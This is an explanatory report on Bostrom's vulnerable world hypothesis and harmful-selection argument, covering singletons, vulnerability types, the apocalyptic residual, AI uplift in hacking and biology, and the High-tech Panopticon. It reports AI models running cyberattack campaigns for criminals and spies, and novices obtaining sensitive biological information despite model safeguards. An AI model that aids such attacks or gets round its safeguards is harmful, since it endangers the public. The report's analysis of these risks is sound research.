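# The Vulnerable World Hypothesis and the Suppression of Harmful Selection: Two Arguments for a World Authority

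## Two arguments that lead to one world authority

The vulnerable world hypothesis is the claim that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world first becomes far better at policing individuals and making states cooperate. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, set it out in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far humanity has drawn white balls, which are beneficial, and grey ones, which are moderately harmful or have both good and bad effects. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Bostrom thinks the present world has little protection against one. States cannot reliably stop a determined individual in advance, nothing reliably makes states cooperate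 when their vital security interests give them reason not to, and human motives vary so widely that a few people would destroy civilization even if doing so badly harmed them. He calls this the semi-anarchic default condition.

An older argument of Bostrom's starts from competition and reaches a similar conclusion. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) he argued that the agents that spread fastest in the long run may lack consciousness, or play, friendship and the other things that make life worth living, and that they may displace the agents that have them. This report calls that process harmful selection. A civilization could keep growing richer and more complex, without any bomb or plague, while the beings who might have enjoyed it disappeared. Bostrom proposed selection suppression, which means deliberately controlling which agents and practices can spread, for instance by taxing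 one kind and subsidizing another. A single country that tried this alone would fall behind rivals that did not, so he concluded that only an authority with no rivals could do it.

Both arguments therefore support centralization, which means moving the power to police, tax or forbid from many independent authorities to one. Most people would regard such an authority as a danger in itself.

### Coordination problems

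In a coordination problem, everyone would be better off if all acted in a certain way, yet each has a reason to act otherwise. Bostrom gives an example in the 2019 paper, in which a private action saves anyone who takes it a fraction of their yearly income, but civilization collapses if half the world's population takes it. If the action saves nothing, hardly anyone will take it. If it saves 1 per cent, a woman who earns 30,000 dollars a year gains 300 dollars by taking it, and her choice contributes less than a billionth of the damage. She is safe and 300 dollars better off if the others hold back, and if they don't, civilization collapses whatever she does. Billions of other people can reason in the same way.

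In this scenario, civilization can fall without anyone being wicked or wrong about the facts. Bostrom guesses that an income gain (X) of less than 1 per cent might be enough to tempt half of humanity, and he points to how little most people give to global charity. He allows that people may sacrifice more to avoid taking part in a harm than to do good. Greater altruism would help only a little. If it took a gain of 2 per cent to tempt people instead of 1, civilization would be saved only when the gain lay between those figures, since it would have survived a smaller gain anyway and would still fall if the gain were larger.

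A rule that bound everyone would help far more, and the woman in the example has good reason to vote for it, since she would rather lose 300 dollars than her civilization. Within a country, a parliament can pass the rule and a police force can apply it. Between countries the problem comes back, because a government that bans the action makes its own people poorer and gains no protection unless enough other governments do the same. Bostrom's historical example is nuclear disarmament. Both superpowers accepted that the danger of annihilation was real, and getting rid of most of the weapons could have saved more than ten trillion dollars, but decades of effort brought only limited reductions. He also notes that governments did deal with the destruction of the ozone layer, through the Montreal Protocol. States sometimes solve such problems, but Bostrom doubts that they would do so reliably when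 the stakes and the temptation to cheat are both at their highest.

### What a singleton is

Bostrom calls an arrangement that could solve these problems for the whole world a "singleton". In *What is a Singleton?* (2005), he defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. This agency can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and it can control the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory.

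A world government is the obvious example of a singleton, but a government of the whole Earth would not be one if independent space colonies or alien civilizations were within reach of it. A singleton also doesn't have to be a government. Bostrom's examples include a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship and a superintelligent machine that no one could threaten. He also includes the case where all sufficiently advanced cultures come to hold the same basic values, so that together they act as one agency.

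One of his examples is a moral code that enforces itself. Suppose the code requires its followers to favour one another. Once enough people have adopted it and can tell who complies, outsiders are at a disadvantage and have a selfish reason to join. The code may then spread to everyone. If it is detailed enough to coordinate the behaviour of the whole world, it counts as a singleton, even without a capital, army or ruler.

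The term also does not imply uniformity. In a mailing-list post of September 1998, Bostrom described a singleton as a power that "does not face any external competition" and said it could choose to have a "tooth-and-claw ecology" inside its borders. The 2005 note compares a singleton to a liberal democratic state, whose citizens pursue many incompatible aims under one set of laws. A machine singleton might be almost undetectable in daily life, acting only to maintain a few background conditions, such as security.

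All of these arrangements can solve global coordination problems, so Bostrom's claim that only a singleton could prevent the problem is much weaker than the claim that only a world government could. A network of treaties so strong that no state could break it might well count as a singleton, so someone who proposes such treaties as the alternative is not really disagreeing with Bostrom. To disagree, they would have to argue that the problem will not arise, or that independent powers could live with it.

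In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, written at the Centre for the Governance of AI, Assadi lists three conditions under which competition might not decide the future: a world government, strong multilateral coordination, and strong defensive advantage, where local authorities are so hard to attack that they can ignore what their competitors do. A world government would normally be a singleton, and a sufficiently tight multilateral system might be one too. A world of secure, independent strongholds would not, so defensive advantage is the only one of the three that is clearly an alternative to Bostrom's proposal.

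The term "singleton" is also so broad that it covers both a moral code and a world dictatorship, though few people would be indifferent between them. Showing that the world needs a singleton therefore does not show that it needs any particular institution.

### Where the two arguments meet

Singletons, Bostrom writes in the 2005 note, could be good, bad or neutral. He then lists four coordination problems that a good one could solve:

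- arms races with weapons powerful enough to cause enormous destruction or extinction, which are costly even if war never comes;
- a race to colonize space that would use up the resources of the cosmos in the process;
- extreme inequality, in which one state, group or person gains a decisive technological lead and uses it to harm or dispossess the rest;
- evolutionary pathways that lead to radically dystopian outcomes, which a singleton could block by changing the conditions that decide who multiplies.

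The list touches on both arguments. Arms races reappear in the vulnerable world hypothesis as one of the ways technology can destroy civilization, and the item on evolution summarizes the 2004 paper. Bostrom treats both as the same kind of problem, in which actors at the top level, because they are independent of each other, produce a result they could have avoided together.

However, the overlap is only partial. All the dangers on the list come from rivalry or from the dominance of one party. The list omits the lone individual who can destroy a city, or the world, and does not care about the consequences. That person is the main reason the 2019 paper calls for preventive policing, meaning monitoring and interception reliable enough to stop almost any highly illegal act before it is done. So the common basis of the two arguments supports global governance, a reliable way to make states cooperate,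 much more than it supports watching every citizen.

### How the arguments developed

The idea that terrible weapons call for a common authority predates both of Bostrom's arguments. After 1945, many of the scientists who had built the atomic bomb favoured international control of nuclear energy, along the lines of the American Baruch Plan. Bostrom's two arguments come from a line of work that began with a 1998 paper about space.

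*Burning the Cosmic Commons*, by the economist Robin Hanson (1998), models a wave of colonists who settle at one star, build up resources there and launch "seeds" towards the next. Hanson assumed that nobody can enforce property rights in unoccupied places, so the first to arrive keeps them, and that colonies differ in their values and are free to act on them. Given enough time, the values of the average colonist stop mattering at the frontier, because colonists who travel more slowly than they could, or who use their resources for other things, fall behind. Those still at the leading edge are the ones that move at the highest speed they can sustain. Each settlement there launches a great many seeds, of which on average one survives to found a new colony.

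Hanson thanked Bostrom for comments on the paper, and Bostrom used it to explain his own idea of a singleton. In a November 1998 post, Bostrom wrote that the race Hanson described was incompatible with a singleton because it would be "globally wasteful". He developed the concept partly as the opposite of an unregulated race. Hanson agreed that coordination was decisive. In *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008), a plainer version of the argument, he wrote that the character of our descendants at the frontier depends on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial period.

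Bostrom extended the reasoning from space colonies to minds in general. A draft of *The Future of Human Evolution* was circulating by May 2001, and the paper came out in 2004. Its argument had appeared in outline in the appendix to Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002), a catalogue of ways humanity could go extinct or permanently lose its potential. Bostrom named arms races in nanotechnology (the construction of machines atom by atom) and "evolution into oblivion" in a single sentence there, as dangers that may need a coordinated global strategy even more than nuclear weapons do. He also expected that self-replicating nanomachines, once they could be built, would soon reach hate groups and perhaps "lone psychopaths". He proposed to restrict the technology, monitor its use and, as a last resort, use force against nations that refused to cooperate.

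The singleton note followed, a written version of remarks from 2002. It is dated 2005 and was published in a journal in 2006. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* appeared as a working paper in 2018 and in the journal *Global Policy* in 2019. By then Bostrom preferred the term "unipolar world order", and he cited the singleton note only in passing.

Hanson replied to the working paper in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. He observed that Bostrom's work had consistently pointed out future problems where more governance could help. Perhaps Bostrom looks for problems that fit a remedy he already had in mind, since he wrote about the singleton some twenty years before the black ball. Or perhaps the absence of any authority above states is a real weakness that shows up repeatedly. We can't tell from this history which explanation is right. But because the two arguments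 come from one author and are built around one concept, they are not independent evidence for the same conclusion, and each has to be judged on its own premises.

### The dilemma

Free and independent actors can bring about a disaster, either through a weapon that someone will use or through a competition that none of them can safely leave. But a power able to restrain them may itself be disastrous. *Existential Risks* lists both dangers: the erosion of core values by evolution, and a repressive global regime stable enough to last. The 2005 note says of a bad singleton that "all the eggs are in one basket", and the 2019 paper warns of a "single point of failure".

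The benefits and dangers of a singleton are hard to separate because both come from its lack of competitors. It can protect slow and valuable ways of life because no rival can punish it for doing so. But if it goes wrong, no neighbour can overtake it, invade it, shelter its refugees or set it a better example.

Let *p* be the probability that a world of independent actors ends in disaster, *r* the probability that the same disaster happens anyway under a single authority, and *q* the probability that the authority itself becomes a disaster. If all these outcomes are equally bad, centralization makes the world safer only when *p* is greater than *r* + *q*. Bostrom's arguments are almost entirely about *p*, as he acknowledges. In the 2019 paper he says almost nothing about the drawbacks of surveillance and global governance, on the grounds that they are already well known, and he does not judge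 the overall balance. In the 2004 paper he likewise separates the claim that only a singleton could prevent the worst from the question of what anyone should promote today.

The strength of the two arguments together depends on three questions. Are the problems similar enough for one authority, with one set of powers, to solve both? Critics of preventive policing have cameras and early arrests in mind, so do their objections also apply to an authority that works mostly through taxes and bans on certain kinds of agent? If one authority took on both tasks, would the case for it grow stronger while its danger stayed the same, or would it need so much power for so long that the danger grew too?

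## The vulnerable world hypothesis, premise by premise

In Bostrom's first argument, the danger of leaving independent actors unrestrained depends on whether the urn holds a black ball. Nobody can put a ball back, because nobody can un-invent a technology. Bostrom knows of no human civilization that destroyed itself with its own inventions, though some fell to inventions made elsewhere. He suggests that the European inventions that made ocean travel and conquest possible amounted to a black ball for the indigenous peoples of the Americas and Australia. He attributes humanity's survival so far to luck, and his main example is the atomic bomb.

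### Easy nukes

In September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard read that Lord Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the day, had dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". Annoyed, Szilard went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction, which makes both reactors and bombs possible. Scientists later found that a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both of which are very hard to produce. Partly for that reason, only nine states have nuclear weapons, and as far as anyone knows no private group has ever had one.

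Bostrom asks what would have happened if an electric current, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass had been enough to make a nuclear bomb. Szilard would have wanted to keep this secret, but he couldn't have persuaded other physicists to stop publishing without telling them why, which would have spread the secret. In reality, the letter he and Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt helped start the Manhattan Project. In Bostrom's imagined history, the president tries to ban nuclear physics instead. Students shut out of their field wonder why, some of them work it out, and scientists abroad make the same discovery independently.

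A ban on the materials would not work either, because the police can seize batteries and close glassworks, but old glass is everywhere. Bostrom expects that extortionists, nihilists and people who just wanted to see what would happen would destroy many cities. In his optimistic version, governments survive by using informants, house raids and on-the-spot executions, in a world without glass or electricity. In the pessimistic one, factions fight nuclear civil wars until nobody is left who can build a bomb. Even then, the knowledge survives or someone rediscovers it, and a recovering civilization faces the same danger again.

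Physics rules out this particular device. The story is meant to show that the difficulty of making a bomb is a fact of nature that nobody chose and nobody knew before doing the research. The physicist Michael Nielsen supports this in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023) by calculating that a one-kilotonne explosion releases about as much energy as $50,000 worth of electricity, so the cost of energy doesn't explain why nuclear weapons are expensive. He also recalls that Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry at the US naval academy, declared "as an expert in explosives" that the atomic bomb would never go off.

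### What the hypothesis claims

The vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, people will at some point acquire capabilities that make civilization's ruin "extremely likely", unless the world has moved far enough out of the semi-anarchic default condition. That condition combines weak preventive policing, weak global governance and a wide range of human motives. Bostrom counts preventive policing as weak unless a state can make it practically impossible for any individual or small group to carry out an illegal act, particularly one that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes. He uses the term "apocalyptic residual" for the few actors who would destroy civilization even if they themselves lost a great deal by it.

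"Devastation" is also precisely defined, as any event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population or a fall in world GDP of more than 50 per cent that lasts for more than a decade. Today 15 per cent would be about 1.2 billion people. That is more than double the share of the population killed by the two world wars and the Spanish flu combined. In the Great Depression, world output probably fell by no more than 15 per cent, and it had regained most of the loss a few years later.

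This bar is very high, but Bostrom deliberately sets it below human extinction because he thinks some harms short of extinction would be bad enough to outweigh reasonable objections to drastic remedies. He expects that even people who deeply distrust government surveillance would accept much more of it if nothing else could prevent the occasional destruction of whole regions. A stricter version of the hypothesis, limited to extinction or the permanent ruin of humanity's prospects, would be harder to establish.

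Bostrom calls the truth of the hypothesis "an open question", though he adds that it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. He thinks the strength of the case for more policing and governance is roughly proportional to the probability of the hypothesis. Someone who gives the hypothesis a one-in-ten chance should therefore still give that case about a tenth of its full weight.

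One can also reject the hypothesis without thinking that technology is safe. Nielsen describes a rival, the "Friendly World Hypothesis", which holds that even if the semi-anarchic condition continues, it is extremely unlikely that any set of capabilities will make the end of civilization nearly inevitable. Many positions lie between the two. A technology that gave civilization a 20 per cent chance of collapse would fit neither hypothesis, but it would still be a very good reason for precautions.

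The first premise is that technological development continues. Bostrom sees little hope of stopping it. He counts ideas, institutions and ideologies as technology, so a complete halt would mean stopping nearly all invention everywhere. He also regards permanent stagnation as a catastrophe in itself. But he thinks it sensible to avoid some lines of research, such as easier ways to enrich uranium, and to speed up protective technologies so that they arrive before the dangerous ones.

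### Four ways to be vulnerable

In a Type-1 vulnerability, a technology becomes so destructive and so easy to use that members of the apocalyptic residual will almost certainly devastate civilization with it. "Easy nukes" is the model case. The easier attacks are, the less damage each one has to do for the same result. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, terrorism would become much more dangerous, but most cities would probably survive. If a year's work by the same team could instead release a disease that killed billions, one success would be enough, and Bostrom expects that civilization would fall within a few years.

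The other types of vulnerability don't require anyone who wants destruction for its own sake. In a Type-2a vulnerability, powerful actors can devastate civilization and have an incentive to do it. By the mid-1960s, both Cold War superpowers had weapons that could survive a surprise attack, notably missiles on submarines, so neither could gain much by striking first. Bostrom imagines a world in which a technology makes submarines easy to track, warheads are easier to destroy, and missile launches are very hard to detect. The side that struck first would then annihilate the other and survive relatively unharmed. Each government might want peace but attack anyway, for fear that the other was about to.

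In a Type-2b vulnerability, a great many people each do a little damage. Bostrom's example is a worse version of global warming, with the planet heating by 15 or 20 degrees Celsius instead of about 3. No single driver or factory owner could cause that, and each would have the usual reasons to keep emitting. The same kind of problem arises with an action that saves everyone a small part of their income but ruins civilization if half of humanity takes it.

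A Type-0 vulnerability is a technology with a hidden risk of accidental catastrophe. In 1942 Edward Teller, a Manhattan Project physicist, worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. His colleagues calculated that it would not, and the first test proved them right. But in 1954 an American bomb test called Castle Bravo yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 6, because scientists had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not contribute to the reaction. Bostrom thinks humanity was lucky that the mistake was in the second calculation and not the first.

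Yet Bostrom doesn't regard an ignited atmosphere as a clean example of Type-0, in which even well-coordinated decision-makers would go ahead because they had misjudged the danger. If the physicists had put the risk at 1 per cent, they might have gone ahead anyway for fear of a German bomb, which would have been a failure of coordination. He prefers the case of a physics experiment that unexpectedly converts the Earth into an exotic form called strange matter. Analysis puts the chance of this at practically nothing, but analysis can contain a hidden flaw.

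### Whether invention is a blind draw

*Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, by the Belgrade astronomer Ćirković, argues that the urn suits a thought experiment but is a crude model of real technology. Engineers develop, test and improve each technology in steps, and each step builds on others. If inventors drew balls at random, nobody could prepare for a particular black ball, and civilization would need a general defence against all of them. Ćirković proposes a map of possible technologies, like the "tech tree" in a strategy game, to show where the dangerous branches lie. A good mechanic can similarly find a fault that mystifies a motorist, because the mechanic knows how the parts connect. Ćirković thinks Bostrom's remedies deal with dangerous inventions only after they have appeared, although people could steer invention itself.

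Bostrom concedes part of this. When he discusses slowing selected technologies, he changes the image so that the balls have textures that hint at their colour, strings tie some of them together, and the urn is shaped like a tube, since some inventions have to come before others. His disagreement with Ćirković is about how much foresight is possible. The history of the bomb gives some support to each. Rutherford, who knew the field as well as anyone, missed the possibility, but Szilard saw it twelve years before the first explosion.

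Nielsen's notes point to a less comfortable consequence of rejecting the blind draw, which is that someone who understands a subject can look directly for dangerous combinations. This weakens the argument that if some easily made substance could wreck the planet, nature would already have produced it by chance. Natural processes combine substances at random and have produced only a tiny fraction of the possible combinations. Nielsen imagines a planet with an atmosphere of carbon dioxide and sands of magnesium, thinly coated with an inert layer. Its inhabitants would never have seen fire and would have no reason to fear it until they had learned a good deal of chemistry. Yet a little oxygen and a strong spark would be enough to start a blaze that could spread across the planet.

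A map of dangerous technologies would also help anyone who wanted to use them. This is Szilard's dilemma again, since a warning precise enough to act on is also precise enough to misuse. Ćirković answers the objection that mapping is too complex, and he places the burden of proof on those who call a map impossible, but secrecy is a separate problem. If only a few trusted people could read the map, somebody would have to choose them and guard it.

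His objection therefore does not refute the hypothesis, which requires only that a black ball be within reach, by whatever route. But it weakens the step from the hypothesis to a general remedy, because the more clearly people can see a danger coming, the more they can prepare for that danger alone. Whether a technology is a black ball also depends on the world's defences. Nielsen observes that whether a microbe causes a pandemic depends partly on existing immunity, and Bostrom allows that a vulnerability can close when protection becomes affordable.

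### How many people would do it

Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual and can't be deterred, which would be more than 8,000 people in a world of 8 billion. He has no measurement to support this figure, but reasons that human character varies so much that for almost any act, however cruel or self-defeating, some small fraction of people will choose it out of hatred, revenge, greed, delusion or curiosity.

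The danger these people pose depends on how many of them can get the technology. If *n* people have access, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of being willing, the chance that at least one is willing is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)ⁿ. The table assumes that people with access are as likely to be willing as anyone else.

| People with access | Expected number willing | Chance that at least one is willing |
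|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 | about 1 per cent |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | about 10 per cent |
| 1 million | 1 | about 63 per cent |
| 10 million | 10 | over 99.9 per cent |
| 8 billion | 8,000 | practically certain |

A technology that only 10,000 specialists can use is therefore a very different problem from one that any student can use. Bostrom suggests that if a dangerous new technique needs rare skills and equipment for its first few years, carefully vetting the people in a few laboratories could cut the risk substantially and allow time for other measures. With 10,000 people, halving the share who are willing would halve the risk, from about 1 per cent to about 0.5 per cent.

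Once everyone has access, halving the residual achieves far less. Bostrom estimates that it would cut Type-1 risk by only 5 to 10 per cent, because nobody knows how destructive the technology would be. If each attack killed a million people, it would take 1,200 attacks to kill 15 per cent of humanity. At 100 million deaths each, it would take 12, and at a billion, two. The number of attackers needed could be anywhere from one to thousands, and Bostrom treats each power of ten as about equally likely. Cutting the residual from 8,000 to 4,000 saves civilization only if destroying it takes more than 4,000 attackers but no more than 8,000.

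On a scale of powers of ten, the step from 4,000 to 8,000 covers 0.3 of one power, and the whole range from 1 to 8,000 covers 3.9. Halving the residual therefore removes 0.3 / 3.9, or about 8 per cent, of the risk. Halving the risk would require shrinking the residual from 8,000 people to about 90. These results depend on the starting point. If incompetence, bad luck and ordinary police work left only 100 of the 8,000 able to strike, halving that number would remove 15 per cent of the risk. The figure of 5 to 10 per cent therefore understates the value of ordinary obstacles.

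Critics doubt that many people want a catastrophe. Most terrorists use violence as a means to something else, and a government can sometimes offer them part of what they want or persuade them that violence won't work. Fewer people want destruction for its own sake, and they may also be less capable and less well connected. Terrible attacks already look feasible, and some people would like to carry them out, yet they rarely happen. Either the attacks are harder than they look, the people who want them are less able than feared, or existing precautions work better than the public realizes.

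Bostrom's best counter-examples are al-Qaeda and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo. Both tried to get nuclear and biological weapons, and he thinks both would probably have used them. Their history confirms that organized groups can want to cause mass destruction, but it also supports the critics, because neither group, despite its money and members, came anywhere near killing on the scale the hypothesis requires.

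The companies that run AI systems now see some of what would-be attackers ask for. Jacob Klein, who heads threat intelligence at Anthropic, told The New York Times (*Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*) that nobody announces, "I want to build a biological weapon to kill everybody". That is mild reassurance at best. Anthropic's own account of these cases, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), treats open malice as a sign of an unsophisticated actor, since more capable ones disguise their purpose as ordinary research. We therefore can't determine how large the residual is from chatbot requests.

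Its size may also change. Ćirković warns against treating dangerous people as a fixed group, and he asks which experiences make someone dangerous. He answers that totalitarian rule and ideology radicalize many of these people. If he is right, the one-in-a-million figure depends partly on politics, and a government's choices can raise or lower it.

### Whether small groups are becoming more dangerous

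The table shows how much depends on access, and Hanson raises the most direct empirical objection on this point. He wrote on Overcoming Bias in November 2018 that he had yet to see anyone produce a data series showing that guns, poisons, germs, aircraft and computer hacking were giving small groups ever more power to do harm, as many people in the technology industry believed. He quoted the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that a person working alone could kill no more people than someone living 200 or 2,000 years earlier.

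He also quoted Anders Sandberg, a researcher at Bostrom's own institute, who had plotted an index of the theoretical lethality of weapons through history. The index rose faster than exponentially up to the hydrogen bomb. Per dollar, though, nuclear weapons and the AK-47 rifle scored about the same, and the heavier weapons needed large support teams. Sandberg had found no strong trend in the damage that small actors could do.

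This is good evidence against the view that black balls are already visibly on their way. It is weaker evidence against the hypothesis itself, which concerns a capability that may appear once, without warning. Nobody could have foreseen Hiroshima from a 1944 chart of the power of bombs. Still, the record covers many inventions, and the most destructive ones have generally needed large organizations to build and use them. Anyone who expects the next ones to be different needs a reason. Bostrom himself remarks that even the attacks of September 11, 2001 were tiny by the standard of the hypothesis.

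Hanson also worries about method. Lawyers say that "bad cases make bad law", and he suspects that policy made for extreme and unlikely scenarios goes wrong in the same way. Some unlikely scenarios call for more governance and others for less, and it is very hard to weigh them against each other. This worry applies to all four types of vulnerability, but his point about missing data applies only to Type-1, because arms races and climate change never depended on what small groups can do.

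### What AI has changed so far

Since 2018, AI has been a possible reason to expect the future to differ from the past record. If lack of skill keeps most people from doing great harm, AI that supplies the skill increases the number who can.

The evidence is clearest for computer hacking. In February 2026 the International AI Safety Report, an expert review, found that fully autonomous attacks "remain limited" because AI systems could not reliably carry out long sequences of steps without human help, according to TechInformed's *AI still can't run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans, report finds*. By September, Anthropic was reporting that "sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers". It said that a political activist, several criminals working separately and a state espionage operator had each used its Claude models to run campaigns against many victims,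 and that each campaign would have taken many skilled people a year earlier. In most of the operations it described, AI carried out or directed the attack, while humans chose the targets and reviewed the stolen material.

Official bodies in Britain have reached similar conclusions. On 1 December, the National Cyber Security Centre published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). The next day, *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs 2026) reported that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra, had beaten the hardest simulated network that the UK's AI Security Institute had built for testing attacks.

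Such abilities also spread quickly. The AI Security Institute found that the leading open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's supervision, were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. A developer's safeguards thus protect the public from a given level of hacking skill for less than a year.

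This partly answers Hanson's challenge, since individuals in one field can now do what recently took a team. But Anthropic selected the most notable cases, so they don't form a data series. The stolen records, extortion and espionage were serious harms, but nowhere near 1.2 billion deaths or a halved world economy.

Biology could come much closer to that threshold, and the evidence there is mixed. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest public trial of its kind. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks in an equipped laboratory to attempt tasks modelled on producing a virus. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use the best AI models of mid-2025. In the AI group, 5.2 per cent completed the core tasks, against 6.6 per cent of the others, a difference that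 could easily be due to chance. The AI group tended to get further through the intermediate steps. Combining all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

Even the top of that range is a small change on the scale of the table. Raising the chance of a willing attacker from 1 per cent to 63 per cent takes a hundredfold increase in the number of people with access, and the trial probably rules out even a threefold effect. The barrier was also never absolute, since five of the 76 beginners who had only the internet finished the core tasks, though they had a laboratory and materials that a lone attacker would have to find.

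AI helps beginners far more with biology done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) set novices difficult biological problems, allowing up to 13 hours for some. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they outscored experts on three of the four tests that had expert results. The AI models often did better alone than when novices used them, so the novices weren't getting all the help the models could give. Almost 90 per cent of participants said they had little trouble getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

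The two studies differ partly because AI can supply knowledge but not practical skill. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) found another reason. Researchers from SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, and RAND, a policy research institute, reviewed the transcripts of the laboratory trial and found that the models had often given wrong advice. Models from 2026 were more accurate. The trial's disappointing result for AI is therefore partly due to faults that developers have since reduced, and it is a poor guide to what beginners could do with current systems.

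Developers have become more cautious too. In 2025 several companies released models with stronger safeguards because their tests couldn't rule out meaningful help to novices who wanted biological weapons, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). Anthropic was confident that its 2025 models fell well short of helping a skilled user with dangerous research, but it says it can no longer give that assurance about its current models. The five biological cases it published in September 2026 involved working scientists, some with state support, and the company did not claim that any of them intended harm. These cases provide little evidence about the lone destroyer. If they point to any of Bostrom's types, it is Type-2a, in which states have their own reasons to develop dangerous capabilities.

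Sir Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, also warned in October 2026 that AI could change the threat from biological weapons. EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026) reported his warning alongside the AI Security Institute's findings that models had improved at answering biology questions but still struggled to complete a design task from start to finish.

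Besides chatbots, researchers build specialized AI tools for biology. According to BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the international review rated 23 per cent of the most capable of these tools as having high potential for misuse. Of those, 61.5 per cent were fully open-source. Only 3 per cent of the 375 such tools surveyed had any safeguards.

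## The proposed remedy: preventive policing and global governance

Even if the vulnerable world hypothesis is true, people could still save civilization by changing the course of technology or leaving the semi-anarchic default condition. Bostrom lists four ways to do this. The first is to restrict technological development. The other three would each remove a feature of the semi-anarchic condition, by giving people less dangerous motives, making preventive policing extremely effective, or making states cooperate through global governance. He thinks restricting technology and changing motives can only help in part, which leaves policing and governance.

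### Slowing the dangerous inventions

Bostrom rules out stopping all invention, so he turns to the order in which inventions arrive. His principle of differential technological development is to slow down dangerous technologies, especially those that threaten humanity's survival, and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangers. The principle makes sense even if every possible technology will be invented eventually. A vaccine is much more useful if it exists before the engineered virus than if it arrives two years after. Delaying a dangerous technology may also give institutions time to get better at handling it.

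Scientists sometimes defend risky work by saying that someone else would do it anyway. Bostrom answers that if a scientist's work doesn't change when a discovery arrives, it is a waste of effort and should stop. If it brings the discovery forward, even by a month, that can matter, because each month without a defence carries some risk. He advises against work on biological weapons and on forms of geoengineering that would let one person drastically alter the climate. He also doubts that the benefits of amateur genetic engineering, such as house plants that glow in the dark, justify teaching more people to do it. He would rather see work on detecting disease outbreaks and secret weapons programmes.

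This approach works only as far as inventors can tell dangerous lines of research from safe ones, the point on which Bostrom and Ćirković differ. And if attack remains easier than defence even when technology is fully developed, inventing things in a better order only postpones the problem.

### Changing what people want

Changing people's motives does little against a Type-1 vulnerability, where a few remaining attackers could be enough to cause the disaster, or against a Type-2b vulnerability, where a small increase in altruism would rarely be decisive. It is more promising against a Type-2a vulnerability, because perhaps only a few governments have the power to cause the disaster. Bostrom remarks that a safe first strike would be much less alarming if the rival powers felt about each other as Finland and Sweden do. He thinks making a few powerful states more peaceful would be difficult,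 but less difficult than changing the minds of nearly everyone who wants mass destruction.

A general improvement in motives could also help indirectly. If many people became slightly more benevolent, their own restraint would not be enough to prevent disaster, but they might support stronger institutions.

Bostrom also considers several narrower measures. Governments can try to keep dangerous information secret, but scientists elsewhere may rediscover it. Under the US Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, defence agencies can order an inventor who applies for a patent to keep the invention secret, but inventors who never apply are not covered. The debate over whether to publish certain research on avian flu may have drawn more attention to the results than publication would have. Restricting materials works better, unless the materials are as common as glass and batteries. The threat of punishment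 has no effect on people who don't care what happens to them. A cautious laboratory achieves little if less cautious ones soon get the same technology.

### The High-tech Panopticon

Preventive policing would stop attacks whatever the attacker's motives. Whether it could work depends on how long an attack takes to prepare, whether others can see the preparations, and whether the police can distinguish them from innocent activity. An attacker who needs a month in a workshop is much easier to stop than one who needs five minutes in a kitchen. Bostrom thinks it plausible that a state that made full use of today's technology could deal with a considerable share of Type-1 vulnerabilities.

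To show what very intensive surveillance might look like, he describes a "High-tech Panopticon". The name comes from the prison that the philosopher Jeremy Bentham designed in the eighteenth century, where an unseen guard could watch any inmate. Bostrom's version works as follows:

1. Everybody wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that cover several directions. People may take it off only where other sensors can watch them, which includes most buildings and vehicles.
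2. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and sound. AI software interprets them in real time, classifying the wearer's activity from hand movements, nearby objects and other clues.
3. If the software detects something suspicious, it sends the feed to a "patriot monitoring station", where a "freedom officer" watches and listens.
4. The officer can speak to the wearer, ask for an explanation or a better view, or send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. The police may arrest someone who ignores repeated warnings.
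5. Software blurs intimate parts of the body, and it can hide faces and name tags until an investigation needs them. Other software and human supervisors watch the officers for signs of abuse.

Encrypted messages would offer little protection from this system, because the cameras could see what people typed and what appeared on their screens.

Bostrom says the details are only illustrative. The tags could be glasses instead of necklaces. A random group of 100 citizens could watch an anonymized feed, and the authorities would see it only if at least 10 of the 100 thought it deserved investigation. In a more limited version, only people on a list of "individuals of heightened concern" would wear the tags.

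Bostrom sees two ways a society might come to accept such a system. It might drift into it, as companies gather more data for advertising and convenience and the public demands action against crimes such as child abuse. Or a disaster might frighten people into accepting it. He expects that if easily made nuclear bombs had already destroyed a few great cities, many people would support imprisoning a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. But without such a warning, the public might never agree to strong measures.

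### What it would cost

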